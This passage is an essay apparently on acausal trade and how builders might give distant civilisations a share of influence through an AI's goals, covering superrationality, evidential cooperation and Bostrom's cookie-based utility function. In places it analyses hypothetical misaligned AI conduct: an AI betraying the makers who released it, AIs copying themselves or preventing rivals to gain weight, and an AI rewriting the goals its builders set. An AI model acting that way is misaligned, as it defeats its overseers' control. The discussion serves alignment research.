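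Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were deciding what its decision procedure does everywhere, including in anyone else's accurate model of it. If two agents follow the theory and each knows that the other does, they can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. Some people conclude that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be generous to almost anyone.

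The conclusion doesn't follow. A paperclip maximiser that accepts functional decision theory cooperates only when it gets more paperclips by doing so. It gives nothing in return when its partner's behaviour doesn't depend on what the maximiser actually does. This happens if the partner will cooperate no matter what, or if the partner wants to reward cooperators but can't tell them from cheats.

This objection is strongest against the hope that an AI on Earth will keep an unspoken bargain with its makers. Suppose humans release a paperclip maximiser and expect it to leave them half the universe in return. The AI has a reason to do so only if its makers would have kept it locked up if it were going to cheat. To do that, they would have had to predict from its code how it would behave long after it surpassed them. If they would have released a treacherous AI just as readily, the AI loses nothing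 by cheating. People who could predict an AI's behaviour that well could probably have built a safe one and would not have needed a bargain.

Trade between distant superintelligences avoids part of this problem, because both sides may be good at prediction. But humanity's AI would have to make its gifts conditional. If it gave a share to every distant AI, including those that would never give anything, a distant AI that chose by prediction alone would have no strategic reason to give. Humans could let their AI judge the recipients, but they would have to build it to do so.

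Even a very small gift may not get around the objection when the other side is humans guessing about a superintelligence. If the giver gives up only a billionth of what it could receive, the other side's behaviour needs to depend on the gift by only one part in a billion. But the AI could examine how the humans reached their decision, see that they never looked at the relevant part of its mind, and conclude that the true dependence was even smaller.

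### Builders who reason alike

Civilisations that can't predict each other may still make correlated decisions if they reach them in similar ways. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter explored this idea in 1983. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes a version in which twenty people receive the same letter and must reply C or D without consulting each other. A player who replies C gives $2 to each of the other nineteen, while a player who replies D gets $5. The letter tells them that they think in similar ways about strange problems like this one.

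Whatever the others do, a player earns $5 more by replying D. But each player gets $38 if everyone replies C and only $5 if everyone replies D. Hofstadter thought that rational players should choose C, because the reasoning that leads one of them to C would lead the others to it too. He compared this to arithmetic, where schoolchildren don't choose what 507 divided by 13 is, and those who work it out properly all get the same answer. He called cooperating for this reason superrationality.

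The players don't have to be identical. If replying C makes each of the others more likely to reply C, a player who does so gives up $5 and can expect to gain $38 times the increase in probability. The exchange is worthwhile if the increase is more than about 13 percentage points.

A civilisation can apply the same test to a share of influence. If it gives one, it expects *b* × P(they give | we give) − *c*. If it does not, it expects *b* × P(they give | we do not). It should therefore give if

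*b* × [P(they give | we give) − P(they give | we do not)] > *c*.

The difference in brackets measures what a civilisation learns about others from its own decision. It must be greater than *c*/*b*, the same threshold that the probability of another year must exceed in the example of neighbours who exchange favours. If the benefit is ten times the cost, the difference must be more than ten percentage points.

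Oesterheld applied superrationality to civilisations that can never interact, an idea now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). In his example, one agent cares only about reducing suffering but lives in a world with little of it left. It can reduce suffering a little further, a gain of 1, or help build a happy society full of art and science, worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about those things. Another agent cares about art and lives in a world that already has plenty of art but also much suffering. If the two think alike, each can take its own willingness to help as evidence that the other will help too.

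It is less clear what "alike" means here. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how to reduce suffering, summarized ECL under its earlier name, multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR), in *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*. The summary uses the example of two agents who must decide whether to press a button. It probably doesn't matter if one button is red and the other blue, or if one agent will get apples and the other money, as long as they want their rewards equally strongly. But if one of them expects to lose by pressing, its choice is weak evidence of the other's. According to CLR, even two people who find superrationality convincing may very rarely be similar enough to rely on it with each other. A large universe helps because it would contain some agents who are similar enough.

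A player can't exploit the correlation by making an exception for itself. Oesterheld, citing a similar discussion by the computer scientist Gary Drescher, imagines a player called Dennis who decides that the rational rule is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Nobody else has a reason to favour Dennis, so players who reason as he does will each exempt themselves, and everyone will end up with $5.

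### Helping one civilisation and benefiting from another

Ordinary trade requires the person you help to help you back, but ECL does not. Suppose that civilisation A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. Each gift takes 1 unit of value from the giver and provides 10 to the recipient. B can do nothing for A, so A has no reason to trade with it. But if all three reason alike, A's decision to help B is evidence that C will decide to help A. If all three give, each has a net gain of 9.

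Oesterheld concludes that a civilisation should help like-minded agents even if they can't help it in return. This matters for the extinct civilisations that have the best moral complaint against a builder who keeps everything. Such a civilisation has nothing to give, but it might have given something if it had survived. If humanity is willing to help it, that may be evidence that a third civilisation will help humanity.

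Oesterheld thinks that helping other agents benefits the helper in this way only if those agents are also superrational cooperators. Like-minded civilisations have no self-interested reason to adopt a policy of giving to agents who would never have cooperated, so a builder who wants to include those agents too has to appeal to the moral claim.

### How far the correlation reaches

Bostrom suggests giving influence to AIs, and a distant superintelligence probably doesn't think much like a committee of humans. It may also have already worked out what other civilisations do, in which case it might see no reason to share. In Oesterheld's example, a postal worker who can predict players' replies almost perfectly tells you that 18 of the other 19 will choose D. Your own choice then gives you almost no further evidence about theirs, so you might as well choose D too.

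But humans have to decide what to build, and other builders have faced the same decision. Humanity's choice could be evidence about what those builders put into their AIs, even if it is no evidence about how a finished superintelligence reasons. A distant superintelligence that can calculate what humans will do might instead respond to its prediction, as in the conditional trades above. The correlation that matters is therefore between humans and other makers of AI, while both are still fairly ignorant.

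That correlation might still be weak. Oesterheld accepts that 99.99% of agents may not correlate with us at all. If a billion do, and our cooperation makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more cooperators. He thinks these many small, mostly independent chances add up to a reliable total, unlike a bet on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. But if the chances all depended on the same disputed theory of choice, they would not be independent, and the total would be zero if that theory were wrong.

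Large numbers also don't help much if each gift has to be divided among everyone. If one recipient in ten thousand is a cooperator and all receive equal parts, each cooperator gets back only a ten-thousandth of the value the average cooperator gives away. To return much more, the gifts would have to go mainly to cooperators or be things that many civilisations can enjoy at once.

Civilisations with our values will also give things away, which is another loss to count. In Treutlein's model, an agent's actions in its own region hardly matter when the universe contains many agents like it. The agent weighs what its values gain from cooperators with different values against what they lose when cooperators with the same values compromise.

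Suppose a thousand other civilisations share humanity's values and nine thousand do not. Each gift from a civilisation with our values sets those values back by 1 unit, and each gift from one of the others advances them by 0.3. If our giving raises every other civilisation's chance of giving by one percentage point, our values gain 27 units from the nine thousand and lose 11, of which 10 come from the thousand and 1 from our own gift. If the increase is only 0.1 percentage points for civilisations with different values, the gain falls to 2.7 while the loss stays at 11, so giving is a mistake. The strength of the correlation therefore matters less than whether it extends to civilisations with different values.

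Oesterheld expects agents who make decisions in the same way to have different values, because almost any values can be combined with a given way of making decisions. CLR observes that people in the effective altruism movement who agree about values often disagree about decision theory, and vice versa. One small group of humans is weak evidence about alien civilisations, and CLR accepts that the assumption is far from trivial. The assumption is plausible, but someone building an AI can't easily check it.

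Giving a share might even make some civilisations less likely to give one. Oesterheld thinks this would be rare, since an agent would have to reason much as we do and then do the opposite. Negative correlation among many agents is also mathematically limited, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C must agree. With *n* agents who each either cooperate or not, the average covariance between pairs can be as high as 1/4 but never lower than −1/[4(*n* − 1)], which is close to zero in a large population.

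It is also uncertain how many powerful civilisations accept this sort of reasoning. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that agents who follow acausal theories may maximise expected utility by those theories' standards without acquiring more resources than others. A builder therefore can't assume that whoever controls the galaxies gained control by being superrational.

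Treutlein describes this kind of cooperation using dependency equilibria, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's action is best given what the others do, so civilisations that can't affect each other pursue their own values at home. In a dependency equilibrium, players have beliefs about how their actions are correlated, and each player's action is best given what it indicates about the others' actions. Every outcome that improves on a Nash equilibrium for all players is a dependency equilibrium. Mutual sharing can therefore be rational in this sense, but so can mutual refusal if the civilisations think their choices are independent.

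A builder still has to decide which beliefs to hold, and Treutlein doubts that it can do this as a separate step before making the choice itself. To know what its own decision indicates, a civilisation has to work out what a similar reasoner would do in a slightly different situation, while that reasoner tries to work out the same about it. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of the paper, gave this as one reason he was sceptical about how much ECL matters in practice for humans.

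### The objection from causal decision theory

Many philosophers would reject the rule for giving because it counts evidence about things the giver can't affect. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) explain the disagreement in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. On evidential decision theory, you should perform the act that gives you the best distribution over outcomes. On causal decision theory, you should do the same while holding fixed whatever is outside your control. A distant civilisation's decision is outside our control, so on the causal theory we would lose *c* by giving to it and gain nothing.

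The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. You can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box and expect to find $1 million in it. Causal decision theorists take both, because their choice can't change what is already in the closed box. In a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

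Newer theories have not ended the disagreement. *On Functional Decision Theory*, written by someone who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, argues that their account is mistaken and explains why it has persuaded few academic philosophers.

Evidential reasoning can also seem to recommend absurd choices. Yudkowsky imagines a study in which 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before age 50, compared with 10% of those who don't. In his example, a gene causes both the abscesses and the habit of chewing gum, and gum protects against the abscesses. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers die of abscesses, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Someone who relied on the overall correlation would give up gum and lose its protection.

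Oesterheld replies first that the correlation in the gum case comes from a gene that influences the decision, whereas superrational players are correlated because they reason in the same way, and some decision theories treat these cases differently. He also replies that even an evidential reasoner might chew the gum, because the gene presumably gives people a craving for it, and a decision based on reading the study is little evidence of that craving. These replies make it harder to dismiss superrationality as a simple confusion between correlation and cause, but they don't show that causal decision theorists are wrong about Newcomb's problem.

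A builder who is unsure which theory is right might still give. Say the builder thinks evidential reasoning has a chance *e* of being correct, and that, if it is, giving would bring an expected benefit *B* through all the correlated civilisations. If the builder can compare the stakes under the two theories, giving is worthwhile when *eB* is greater than *c*. In a large universe *B* could be enormous, and Treutlein notes that any nonzero confidence in evidential decision theory may be enough to take ECL into account. But it isn't obvious that the stakes are comparable, and it is uncomfortable to act on a theory one thinks is almost certainly false because the benefit would be so large if it were true. The argument is much more reasonable for someone who thinks evidential theories have a serious chance of being right.

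### Choosing before the coin lands

Sometimes people would want to have committed in advance to an action that will leave them worse off when they take it. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor flips a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. Before the flip, a commitment to pay is worth $4,950 on average, but once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses you $100. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it follows the policy that would have been best to adopt before it learned how the coin landed.

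Suppose a coin flip awards 100 units of resources to one of two civilisations, and each civilisation's utility is the square root of the number of units used on its behalf. Without sharing, the winner gets a utility of 10 and the loser gets 0, so each can expect 5 before the flip. If the winner gives the loser 1 unit, the winner gets about 9.95 and the loser gets 1, which raises the average to about 5.5. If the winner gives half, both get about 7.1.

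Once the coin has landed, a winner that gives away half loses almost 3, and the loser can never repay it. A winner that makes updateless choices gives anyway, because both sides would have welcomed a rule of giving half before the flip. This resembles choosing behind a veil of ignorance, but it does not depend on fairness, because each civilisation is trying to do as well as it can for itself, judged from before it knew whether it would win.

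An updateless civilisation that shares when it wins, and gets nothing when it loses, does worse than 5. So sharing is still worthwhile only if the other civilisation's behaviour depends on the first one's policy, through prediction or similar reasoning. Suppose the other would never give to a civilisation that kept everything, but gives with probability *s* to one that shares. Giving 1 unit is then worthwhile if *s* exceeds about 5%, while giving half requires *s* to exceed about 41%.

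Updateless choice also avoids the problem in the postal worker example. If all the players commit to C before they hear any predictions, a prediction that the others won't choose C can no longer come true by leading players to abandon C. A civilisation could likewise settle its policy before its AI learns too much about everyone else. Oesterheld thinks that people who accept non-causal decision theories would choose to be updateless about anything they learn in future.

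Causal decision theorists can accept part of this, since they see the point of a commitment that will cause someone to make a favourable prediction about them later. But they see no point in committing for the sake of civilisations whose choices the commitment won't causally affect. Oesterheld sees an exception under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If the world keeps splitting into branches, a commitment made now carries over to all the later branches, so even a causal decision theorist has some reason to arrange cooperation among them.

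It isn't obvious how much knowledge an updateless agent should set aside. An agent that ignores which side of a coin came up still knows what it wants. If it also ignored its own values, it would have to provide for every kind of agent it might have turned out to be, and an agent that already knows its values has little self-interested reason to do that. Humanity doesn't need to ignore its values, because it can choose a policy before it learns whether its AI will work as intended or how large a region it will control.

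### Where the gains come from

None of these mechanisms helps unless *b* is larger than *c*. Suppose two civilisations each value every unit of resources equally, however many they already have, and are equally good at producing what either one wants. If each gives the other 10 units, each gains exactly as much as it loses, so any resources spent arranging the exchange would leave them worse off. The coin flip doesn't help such civilisations either, just as sharing didn't raise their average behind the veil of ignorance.

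A civilisation that wants as many happy lives as possible, and doesn't care where, is close to this case. It could use its resources to create happy lives at home. It could also spend the same resources on paperclips in the hope that a paperclip maximiser elsewhere would create happy lives in return, but then it would risk the trade failing.

Both can gain from the exchange if they are better placed to do different things, as the suffering reducer and the lover of art are. Both can also gain if one of them values the first units in a region more than later ones. In an example from Treutlein, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Every unit spent on Alice's goals, in either region, is worth 1 to her. Spending *x* units on Bob's goals in one region is worth √(2*x*) to him, so each further unit spent there adds less. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice scores 10 and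 Bob about 3.2. If Alice instead spends 2 units on Bob's goals and Bob spends 3 on hers, Alice scores 11 and Bob scores 4.

Bob gives more than he receives but still gains, because his first units in Alice's region are worth more to him than his last units in his own. Treutlein explains that, in general, both parties can gain from further trade until the rate at which one can convert its own satisfaction into the other's is the same in both regions.

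Humans with resource-satiable values could make a similar deal with a paperclip maximiser. In a coin flip for 100 units between humanity, which still values resources at their square root, and a maximiser that values each unit at 1, humanity could agree to give 2 units if it wins, and the maximiser to give 1. Humanity's average would rise from 5 to about 5.4, and the maximiser's from 50 to 50.5. So only one side needs resource-satiable values, provided that it gives more than it asks for and each side's gift really depends on the other's.

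The gains can shrink quickly when suitable partners are scarce. Treutlein models two kinds of agent with equal resources, each of which may think its own kind is more common. Suppose both kinds value spending at its square root and adopt the shared rule that is best for each. If an agent thinks half of all agents are of the other kind, it gives away half its resources and its expected value rises by 41%. If it thinks a quarter are, it gives away a tenth and gains about 5%. If it thinks only a tenth are, it gives away little more than 1% and gains about 0.6%. When partners are scarcer, agents receive fewer gifts and each gift is smaller, so the gains fall roughly with the square of the other kind's frequency. They fall more slowly if value grows with the logarithm of resources, because the first units given to the other kind are then worth even more compared with the last units kept.

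## How a share could be written into an AI's goals

Two civilisations gain most from an exchange when each wants something the other can provide with few resources. A builder could deliberately create this situation by giving its AI a porous value, which distant AIs can satisfy with almost no resources. Bostrom compares such a value to a sponge, which fills a large volume but leaves room in it for other things.

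### Paying for cookies

Suppose the builders pick a small object, such as a particular one-megabyte data file, which Bostrom calls a cookie. They give their AI the goal that at least one cookie exist in every Hubble volume, a region of space about as large as the part of the universe we can observe. The AI can easily make a cookie in its own volume, but not in volumes it will never reach. An AI in one of those volumes could make one there with a negligible part of its resources.

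Humanity's AI therefore has a reason to trade. It predicts which distant AIs would build a cookie in return for influence, and it uses some of its own resources as those AIs would want. The distant AIs predict this, so they build their cookies. One cookie per volume is enough, so they can use everything else for their own goals.

This arrangement fits the strategic claim well because the AI's gifts are conditional, giving influence only to those it expects to build a cookie. It fits the moral claim badly because civilisations that died out early, which have the strongest complaint against a builder who keeps everything, can't build cookies and so get no influence.

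A builder who wanted to include other agents could write their wishes into the AI's goals directly. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) proposes something similar for agents that share an AI's environment, adding a term to the AI's reward that reflects how its actions affect their future welfare and freedom to act. Since the AI may not know what the others value, this term uses a set of possible value functions, each with a probability. Two "caring coefficients" weight the original reward and the added term. Bostrom's design refers only to cookies, not to what distant AIs want. Those AIs get their way to some extent because they can exchange cookies for influence.

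Humans would benefit strategically, though not from the cookies themselves, if other builders reasoned in the same way and gave their own AIs porous values. Humanity's AI could then use very few resources to gain influence over those AIs by building the cookies they wanted.

### The formula

Builders don't have to choose between a porous value and their main goal. Bostrom combines the two in a single utility function:

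U = U₁(1 + γU₂) + εU₂, if U₁ ≥ 0

U = U₁(1 + γ − γU₂) + εU₂, if U₁ < 0

U₁ is the main goal, which might be to carry out humanity's CEV. U₂ is the porous value, which always lies between 0 and 1 and could be the fraction of alien AIs that have built a cookie. The weight γ (gamma), which is at least zero, sets how much the porous value matters. The last term contains ε (epsilon), an arbitrarily small number.

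Say γ is 0.1 and the AI scores 100 on its main goal. Ignoring the tiny last term, U is 100 if no alien AI has built a cookie, 105 if half have, and 110 if all have.

The formula multiplies the two goals because nobody knows in advance how large U₁ will become. If the builders added a bonus of up to 10 points for cookies, it would matter to an AI that scored 100 on its main goal but hardly at all to one that scored a trillion. Multiplication keeps the maximum bonus at a tenth of U₁ in both cases. When U₁ is zero, multiplying it has no effect, so only the ε term rewards cookies.

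The second line is needed when U₁ is negative. If U₁ is −100, the first line would give −100 without cookies and −110 if every alien AI built one, so the AI would use resources to prevent cookies. The second line gives −110 without cookies and −100 if every alien AI builds one.

### How much the AI would pay

Bostrom illustrates the formula with a failed attempt at CEV that produces a paperclip maximiser. With paperclips as its only goal, the AI might not trade, because it may value only the paperclips it has made itself and may dismiss the far-fetched scenarios in which trade would bring it many more. With the composite utility function, it would still want cookies.

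Suppose this AI controls 10¹¹ galaxies, γ is 0.1, and each galaxy yields the same number of paperclips. If a trade would persuade 1% of alien AIs to build a cookie when none of them otherwise would, U₂ rises from 0 to 0.01, which multiplies the AI's score by 1.001. It would give up *x* galaxies for this as long as

(10¹¹ − *x*) × 1.001 > 10¹¹.

It would therefore give up at most about 10⁸ galaxies, a thousandth of what it has. Bostrom puts the figure at 10⁹, which would be right if γ were 1 or if the trade persuaded 10% of alien AIs.

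The error carries over to his estimate of how much would reach humans. He supposes that the alien AIs capture only 1% of the gains from the trade, that only 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have only 1% of the decision power within these AIs. The three percentages multiply to one in a million. He concludes that a thousand galaxies would go to humans, but starting from 10⁸ galaxies gives a hundred.

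His argument still holds after the correction because human values can partly be satisfied with limited resources, so a hundred galaxies are nearly as good as a thousand. The percentages are also guesses, and any of them could be wrong by much more than a factor of ten. Humans would still get a whole galaxy if the percentages multiplied to one in a hundred million. They would get nothing if no alien AI cared about them. The estimate also assumes that the other alien AIs are, on balance, indifferent to humans.

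The share of the gains that goes to the alien AIs is especially hard to estimate. Each of them can build its cookie with almost no resources and so might accept a very small share. But U₂ counts every AI separately, so nobody else can supply the cookie that one AI withholds. If the alien AIs captured all the gains, humans would get ten thousand galaxies. The gains also have to be divided when agents trade without cookies. In the exchanges that Treutlein models, agents in every universe pursue a mixture of everyone's goals and have to settle on the proportions.

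The weight γ also limits how much the AI would give up. The best possible trade raises U₂ from 0 to 1, which multiplies the AI's score by 1 + γ. An AI that values every galaxy equally would give up at most γ/(1 + γ) of its galaxies for this, which is one eleventh (about 9%) when γ is 0.1 and half when γ is 1.

This limits the AI's loss as measured by its main goal, which may differ greatly from the share of resources it gives away. If U₁ grew with the square root of resources, the AI would give up to 17% of them away. If a single galaxy gave 99% of the highest possible score, the AI would be willing to trade away all the others, since 0.99 × 1.1 is more than 1. Builders with resource-satiable values therefore can't rely on γ alone to keep most of their region.

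The limit also depends on which outcome scores zero. Normally this doesn't matter, because adding 1,000 to the score of every outcome leaves an AI's choices unchanged. But suppose an AI has 100 units of resources, each worth 1. With γ at 0.1, it would give up at most about 9 units to have every alien AI build a cookie. If the builders first add 1,000 to every value of U₁, it would give up to all 100, because 1,000 × 1.1 equals the 1,100 it started with. Bostrom doesn't specify which outcome should score zero, so a γ of 0.1 could mean a modest share or a very large one.

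### What makes a good cookie

Bostrom lists five requirements for the cookie:

- A superintelligence can build it cheaply, because resources spent on cookies benefit nobody.
- Humans can program it, perhaps long before they can program anything as complicated as CEV.
- Another human-level civilisation would struggle to discover it. Otherwise the AI might pay civilisations that made cookies by accident or had little to offer.
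- Another superintelligence can easily discover it, since nobody will build a cookie without knowing what it is.
- Superintelligences are unlikely to produce it as a side effect of something else, or can at least avoid doing so.

The builders could drop the third requirement if they counted only cookies made by superintelligences. But they would then have to define a superintelligence in code.

A data file is the most obvious candidate. It takes few resources to make, and an AI might be able to recognise one without making assumptions about the local physics. But it is hard to choose a file that a superintelligence could guess and a human-level civilisation could not. Bostrom suggests looking for a somewhat obscure Schelling point, which is game theorists' term for an option that people choose without communicating because it stands out. For example, two people who must meet in a city without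 having arranged a place may both go to the main railway station.

The distant AI can make many guesses. According to Bostrom, a superintelligence could easily make a septillion (10²⁴) different cookies if each took no more to make than a floppy disk. That is enough to try every possible string of 79 binary digits. A one-megabyte file has about eight million such digits, so the AI would have to derive nearly all of them by reasoning that any superintelligence would repeat, and could guess only a few dozen.

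A designer might want to choose a cookie that only human-like civilisations could find, since their AIs might be kinder to humans. Bostrom considers a file that contains the human genome, with enough tolerance to accept any individual human's. An AI whose makers had the same DNA could find the genome in its own history, while other AIs would have far too many possible genomes to guess from.

This fails whether the universe is small or large. In a small universe, probably nobody else has our DNA, so nobody can find the cookie. A universe large enough to contain other species with our DNA will also contain a vast number of species with different DNA, many of which will have built AIs that treat their builders' genomes as cookies. An alien AI could then build almost any genome and expect it to be some AI's cookie, so the cookie would no longer select partners with a human-like origin.

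### Counting the cookies

The builders also have to decide how U₂ depends on the cookies that exist. The simplest choice is to set U₂ to the fraction of Hubble volumes that contain a cookie. But if only one Hubble volume in 10²⁰⁰ contains a superintelligence, all the superintelligences together can raise U₂ by only 10⁻²⁰⁰. With γ at 0.1, humanity's AI would then give up at most 10⁻²⁰¹ of its resources, which is far less than one atom of the observable universe, so the porous value would have no practical effect. Superintelligences that rare are a serious possibility, since Bostrom thinks it arguably unlikely that anyone else exists in our observable universe.

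U₂ could instead be the fraction of superintelligences that build a cookie, which doesn't depend on how rare superintelligences are. However, this rewards AIs for copying themselves. If there are a hundred distant AIs, each controls 1% of U₂, but one that makes 99 copies of itself will control about half. The others could respond by copying themselves too. Bostrom warns that together they might waste as many resources in this contest as they could win from it.

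His remedy is an origin filter, which leaves out any superintelligence that another one created, directly or indirectly. An AI then can't increase its weight by copying itself, but it could still do so by preventing rivals from arising.

Humanity's AI would have a similar incentive. If one of a hundred distant AIs builds a cookie, preventing fifty of the others from existing would double U₂. Humanity's AI probably couldn't do this, but it might assign a small probability to being able to. Bostrom mentions that it might try to stop "baby universes" from forming. He suggests leaving out every AI that humanity's AI could have affected, including by preventing its existence. This slightly raises the chance that no AI qualifies, in which case the porous value drops out, but he thinks that might be better than creating a motive to interfere.

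Filters could also favour AIs that seem more likely to be kind. A builder might believe that AIs modelled on whole brains are friendlier than AIs produced by genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution. U₂ would then count only the brain-based AIs. Bostrom doesn't endorse this belief. He also considers filtering by the time between some evolutionary milestone and the AI's creation, which might indicate how careful its makers were. A filter for human-friendly values would work better, but it looks very hard to program.

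### Many buyers and many sellers

Humanity's AI has a limited amount of influence to give. Suppose that influence is worth as much to the distant AIs as the resources needed to make a billion cookies. If a thousand distant AIs each make one cookie, each gets influence worth a million times the resources it used. If a billion do, each gets back only as much as it used, so none gains anything. If more than a billion could make one, Bostrom expects each to do so with only some probability.

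He would therefore have the AI ignore cookies made outside a limited catchment area. A fixed volume of space is a poor choice, because estimates of how common alien AIs are range over many orders of magnitude. He prefers to count the *N* closest AIs, where closeness might include similarity as well as distance. This also gives U₂ a clear meaning in an infinite universe, where the fraction of infinitely many AIs that build a cookie may be undefined. But it leaves out everyone beyond the nearest *N*, however strong their moral claim to a share.

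The opposite problem arises if many AIs want cookies. Distant AIs may then build every plausible kind, whatever humanity's AI does, so humanity's AI could enjoy those cookies and keep all its influence. If every AI did this, none would give up influence for cookies and the cookies would disappear. AIs would therefore still have some reason to trade, but perhaps very little trade would continue.

To prevent free riding, Bostrom suggests an exclusivity clause, under which a cookie counts only if its maker built it specifically to trade with humanity's AI. His proposed test compares the actual world with one in which the AI had wanted a different type of cookie. The clause is satisfied if the actual world contains one more cookie of the original type than the other world does.

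This test is hard to pass because a distant AI never observes humanity's AI. Its output can differ between the two cases only if it predicts what this particular AI wants. If it builds a cookie because millions of AIs probably want that type, changing what one of them wants makes no difference. The clause would then exclude nearly every cookie, leaving humanity's AI with almost nothing to reward.

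Builders could also encourage trade by making their AI value things more the earlier they exist. Since the AI can't build anything in the past, it would trade with AIs that arose earlier. But if it discounts by 1% a year and extends this backwards, something built a thousand years earlier is worth about 21,000 times as much, and the AI would become preoccupied with unlikely scenarios involving extremely early trading partners. Bostrom suggests that the advantage of being early could level off at some point. Even so, early AIs might use as many resources competing for the trade as they expected to gain from it.

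### Following hypothetical instructions

In Bostrom's original design, humanity's AI tries to copy whatever alien superintelligences build. It can't know their structures exactly, so it needs a measure of similarity. A crude physical measure might treat a large human as more similar to a cylinder of the same size and mass than to a small human.

He later considered the message version, in which the AI runs whatever program it predicts an alien AI would send in reply to an imaginary message. This version needs no measure of similarity, and it uses the alien AI's skill at putting values into code. The alien AI could also tell its counterpart to account for local circumstances.

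Many alien AIs would give different replies, so the builders need a way to combine those replies. Bostrom imagines running the programs in secure compartments, where they negotiate a joint proposal for what humanity's AI should do. An origin filter is useful here too.

In a simpler version, humanity's AI looks for beacons, distinctive signs that alien AIs build because they expect someone to search for them. This requires no imaginary messages, but the alien AIs would have to choose their instructions without knowing much about humans, and they might use enormous resources to make their beacons prominent.

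Following instructions gives distant AIs influence more directly than a porous value does. They don't have to guess a cookie or make anything, and an AI with few resources can count as much as one with many. Following instructions therefore suits the moral claim somewhat better. But distant AIs don't have to give anything in return, so one that would never share gets as much influence as one that would, unless the builders add a filter.

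*Superintelligence 21*, an online reading group's discussion of a chapter from Bostrom's book on superintelligence, raises another problem. One participant pointed out that the approach can't work if every possible civilisation uses it, because each AI would be waiting for instructions from the others, so someone has to build an AI with goals of its own. Another suggested that AIs could avoid waiting on each other by using local information, such as how much energy each has left. A porous value avoids the problem as long as each AI also has a main goal, which gives it something to seek from the trade.

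A participant in the same discussion worried that the most accurate way for the AI to predict alien replies might be to simulate entire alien civilisations, whose members could suffer. The participant would rather have the AI consider slightly different versions of humanity that had taken AI safety more seriously and waited a few hundred years before building anything. That would be safer for the aliens but give them no influence. Trading for cookies could involve the same simulations, since each side has to predict the other.

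Others have worked out similar designs in more detail, using humans as the source of the instructions. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defines a goal by what a hypothetical process would output. As *Superintelligence 21* summarises the proposal, the AI adopts the values that a virtual human would report after receiving vast computing power and the ability to make virtual copies of himself. The virtual human is the simplest mathematical system that fits detailed measurements of a real person. Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution, but believed it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences.

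Leake and Persson set out the mathematics of a related plan, called question-answer counterfactual intervals, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*. The plan relies on what a person would have answered if they had received a different question, and Leake and Persson believe they have filled in most of the critical details. These projects suggest that builders could eventually define an imaginary message precisely. But both projects start from a real human on Earth, and nobody has measurements of an alien AI from which to reconstruct it.

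### What builders would still have to specify

Both of Bostrom's main designs depend on the AI recognising other superintelligences in its own model of the world. The builders would have to write a test for this before knowing how the AI would represent anything. They would also have to define what would have happened in situations that never occur, either to interpret the imaginary message or to apply the exclusivity clause. For the message, they would need an interface through which a hypothetical AI can state its wishes, and a rule for combining the replies. For the porous value, they would need a cookie, a catchment area, a zero point for U₁ and a main goal.

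Porous values also work only if acausal trade leads to a generally cooperative outcome. Bostrom replies that a good future may require this anyway, even if nobody tries a Hail Mary. That may be true, but builders who use a porous value would still have to give their AI a decision theory that allows it to trade.

A cookie attracts trade only if distant AIs believe that humanity's AI wants it. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* discusses a similar case, in which Alice makes herself care about something harmless so that anyone who wants to threaten her will threaten that instead of what she originally valued. Whether this works depends on what the threatener believes about her goals, so she might be tempted just to pretend, at the risk that he sees through it. Pretending to want the cookie would be useless against a distant AI that could predict whether it would get its influence.

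A fixed set of weights may also be inefficient when the parties disagree about facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) studies a machine that serves several people with different beliefs. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for another. The paper proves that such a policy must judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, and must shift weight over time towards those whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. If two people start with equal weight, and one thinks an observation is 80% likely while the other thinks it is 40% likely, the first should have twice the weight of the second once it occurs.

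A builder who wrote the distant AIs' wishes directly into the goal, or combined their instructions, would need a rule for shifting influence among them. A porous value leaves those shifts to the AIs, since γ is the weight of the cookies and not of any particular recipient. The AIs could agree that each gets more influence if its predictions about humanity's region come true.

Finally, the AI might not keep the weights its builders chose. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) argues that a paperclip maximiser could expect more paperclips if it changed its own goals to influence how other AIs treated it. In a highly competitive environment, it might keep making such changes until paperclips had only a small percentage of the weight. The argument requires other AIs to observe its goals at least partly. Distant AIs can't do this, but they might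 be able to predict its goals. If distant AIs gave more to partners with a higher γ, humanity's AI would have a reason to raise its own, and could end up giving away much more than its builders intended.

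## Whose values count, and how large the share should be

Whichever design builders choose, they have to decide who receives influence and how much. The moral and strategic arguments often support different answers to both questions, so a builder who accepts only the moral arguments would write a different rule from one who accepts only the strategic arguments.

### Who receives a share

The widest group of recipients would be every agent that could exist. Neither argument seems to support including all of them, because an agent that exists nowhere has no complaint and gives nothing to anyone. A narrower group is every agent that actually exists.

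A builder could narrow the group further, to agents that would reciprocate or to agents whose choices correlate with humanity's. These groups only partly overlap. An alien AI might trade by prediction without reasoning as humans do, and a like-minded civilisation that died out can't reciprocate.

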